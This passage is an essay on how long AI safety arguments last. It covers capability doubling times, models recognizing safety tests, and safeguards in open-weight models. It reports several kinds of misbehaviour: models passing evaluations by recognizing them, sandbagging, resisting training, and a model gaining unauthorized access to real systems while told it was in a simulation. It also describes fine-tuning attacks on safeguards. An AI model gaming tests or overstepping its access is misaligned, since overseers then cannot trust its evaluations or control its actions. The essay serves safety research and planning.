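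A developer can estimate how long a margin of safety will last if it knows how fast models are improving. METR measures progress with time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. If a model has a horizon of H hours, the danger begins at D hours, and horizons double every m months, the time left is

m × log₂(D/H).

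If a model can handle tasks one eighth as long as the danger level, that length must double three times to reach it. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that it doubles about every 3.6 months, so a safety argument based on what the model cannot do would last about 10.8 months. At METR's older estimate of seven months per doubling, the argument would have lasted 21 months.

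| Model's horizon, as a share of the danger level | Doublings left | Time left at 3.6 months per doubling | Time left at 7 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 1 | 3.6 months | 7 months |
| One eighth | 3 | 10.8 months | 21 months |
| One sixty-fourth | 6 | 21.6 months | 42 months |

Even a large safety margin doesn't last long when progress is exponential. A developer whose model is at one sixty-fourth of the danger level has a margin eight times as wide as one whose model is at one eighth, but only twice as much time before the model reaches that level.

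Kinniment and colleagues found that public models could handle tasks of up to 27 hours. In the example, a model with that horizon would reach the danger level at 216 hours (about five and a half weeks of full-time work). But nobody has shown that any particular catastrophe takes 216 hours of work, and the danger level is probably the hardest number in the formula to estimate.

The time horizons are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalyzed METR's data and found that the doubling time never moved by more than 10%. But the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the estimates of how long people take are systematically wrong. An error that large is worth 1.2 doublings. With the danger level held fixed, 10.8 months could really be anything from 6.5 to 15.1. (If the developer estimated the danger level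 from the same kind of human times, some of the error would cancel out.)

The choice of tasks also affects the estimated rate. When METR (2026) changed its set of tasks in January, its estimate of the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. That change alone would shorten the time a three-doubling margin lasts from 10.7 months to 8.8.

Time horizons are also a rough guide to difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) compared how long 228 tasks take people with how hard they are for 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30, so raising a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Outside the 2-to-30-minute range, difficulty rises fairly steadily each time task length doubles. This makes the formula more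 reasonable for today's models, at least up to the longest tasks anyone has measured.

A 50% success rate may also be the wrong threshold. An attacker who can retry easily may need a much lower rate, so the danger could arrive before the horizon reaches D. On the other hand, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that AI agents do substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole than when a program checks it. Real attacks may be more like the tasks that people judge as a whole, so the danger could also arrive later. And METR's tasks are mostly about software, so the trend may be a poor guide to laboratory biology or to manipulating people.

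Finally, the pace of progress can change. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. If the pace doubled again, 10.8 months would become 5.4. A developer therefore shouldn't plan around a single date, but the formula is still useful because it requires a developer to state its assumptions and shows that the answer is more likely to be months than years.

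### Tests that a model may recognize

Some safety tests measure how a model tends to behave instead of what it can do. For example, a developer might give a model an opportunity to deceive its user and check whether it does. If the model can recognize the test, its good behavior may be weak evidence of how it would behave elsewhere. A test that works only because models can't recognize it is therefore also a safeguard that exploits a weakness.

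Models were already fairly good at recognizing tests in 2025. Needham, Edkins and colleagues showed models a mixture of tests and real conversations for *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Models have improved a great deal since then. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic says one limitation of its misalignment assessment is that models may recognize tests more often than the company believes.

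A small improvement in a model's ability to recognize tests can make a set of tests much less likely to catch it misbehaving. A model that always misbehaves unless it recognizes a test has about a 12% chance of getting through 20 tests without being caught if it recognizes 90% of tests. If it recognizes 99%, the chance is about 82%. These figures assume that the tests are independent, but tests from one developer often share a style, so a model that recognizes one may recognize the rest.

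Capability tests have a similar problem because a model could deliberately do badly on them, which researchers call sandbagging. Training the model on demonstrations should expose most hidden abilities, though Clymer and colleagues warn that a sufficiently advanced system might resist the training. Monitors that read a model's written reasoning work only while the model can't do much dangerous planning without writing it down.

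A model can also mistake a real situation for a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cybersecurity exercises with the same kind of configuration mistake that let Claude Mythos 5 reach PyPI. Claude's instructions said it was in a simulation, and it gained unauthorized access to real companies' systems. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and missed one of the four incidents. A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts found all four and nothing else as serious.

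These incidents weaken the case for solving the recognition problem by presenting everything to the model as a test. A model that believes it is always in a simulation may do things in the real world that it would otherwise avoid. The models in these exercises also ran without the usual safeguards against hacking, as is standard in such tests, so the missing network barrier mattered more.

### Safeguards inside open-weight models

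When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can keep a copy, change it and run it without a filter. A safeguard inside those weights is therefore a release-once safeguard, the closest match in AI safety to a protective perturbation on a published painting.

Early attempts looked promising in their developers' own tests. In August 2024, *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* presented a training method meant to make it hard to restore a model's harmful abilities through further training, known as fine-tuning. It described the method as the first to survive the rigorous attacks its developers tried. In December, *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, by Qi, Wei and colleagues, showed that small changes to the tests, such as different fine-tuning settings, could make seemingly durable safeguards fail. If failure under altered settings counts as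 a defeat, the method lasted about four months.

Kuo, Smith and Yadav later found in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) that attackers may not need to fine-tune the model at all. The defenses rested on the assumption that a model had to learn harmful behavior, but a model usually picks up a lot of harmful knowledge in its original training. As with Glaze, the attackers needed no advance in AI. Kuo and colleagues used simple, well-known methods to raise the success rate of attacks on protected models from below 10% to between 16% and 96%.

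Keeping the knowledge out of the model in the first place may be a more lasting approach. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), researchers removed text related to biological threats from the training data and trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. These models resisted fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens of such text, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards withstood, and were no worse at unrelated tasks.

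Filtering dangerous information out of a model's training data deliberately creates an inability, which is harder to undo than a refusal because the attacker has to teach the model what it lacks. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information that somebody gave them, for example through a search tool, so the safeguard depends partly on what other tools can supply. An attacker might combine a filtered model with a better search agent released later, without changing the model's weights.

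Developers can avoid relying on the safeguard by measuring what a model can do without it. *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) found little public evidence that leading open-weight developers did this rigorously. A month later, in August 2025, OpenAI published an example, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. Its researchers trained gpt-oss, the company's open-weight model, to be as capable as possible at dangerous biology and hacking. The resulting model still did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company rated below its threshold for high risk in both areas. OpenAI released the gpt-oss weights partly because of this result.

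That is a much better basis for release than a refusal that fine-tuning can remove. It still depends on the training methods of 2025, and anyone with the weights can try better ones later. But unlike a painting, which can remain worth copying for decades, an old model becomes less useful to attackers once stronger ones are freely available. A safeguard that makes a dangerous ability hard to extract for two or three years might therefore last for most of the time that the model is an attacker's best choice.

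### What developers can do that artists can't

When a developer argues that a closed model is safe because it can't do something harmful, the argument only has to hold for that model. If tests show convincingly that the model can't run a cyberattack, that conclusion isn't disproved when its successor can, although it would be a mistake to apply it to the successor. Better scaffolding can still make the old model more dangerous, but its developer can watch for this and withdraw the model.

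Testing before release also leaves a gap, because a company may use a model internally long before the public can. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI from 16 February to 16 March. In a progress report that June, METR (2026) said that periodic assessments of a whole company looked much more promising for misalignment than a single check at each model's release.

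A safety case should also name the inability it depends on. "The model is not capable enough" is hard to test again, but with "the model can't break into a patched server without expert help", it is clear which result would overturn the argument. Anthropic has partly done this. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the company argued that its assessment of Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 would also apply to future models, but only within a specified scope.

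The company then needs to set a retest date well before the argument is likely to fail, much as cryptographers plan when to retire an encryption method. In the example with three doublings left, the best estimate of how long the argument would hold was 10.8 months, and the lower estimate was 6.5. If the company would need three months to build and test new protections, it should retest within three and a half months. If the pace of progress doubled, the lower estimate would fall to about 3.2 months, and the company would have to start building the new protections almost at once.

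A date shouldn't be the only trigger for reassessing a system. Clymer and colleagues want auditors to monitor systems continuously and revoke a certificate as soon as evidence invalidates the safety case, for instance when users find a new jailbreak. They also suggest that outside experts present a "risk case" against the developer, as in a trial, because a developer may miss gaps in its own argument. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, doubts that anyone can put a confident limit on the risk of losing control of AI, even for a period of months. If that doubt is justified, a company can use a retest date to schedule its next check, but the date can't guarantee that the model is safe until then.

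The company also needs another argument ready for when the first one fails. This will usually be a control argument, based on filters, monitoring and restricted access, all of which the company can update on its own servers. But the new protections need testing too. Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that its classifiers against chemical and biological misuse had gone eleven months with a gap the company hadn't noticed, slightly longer than the inability argument in the example would have lasted.
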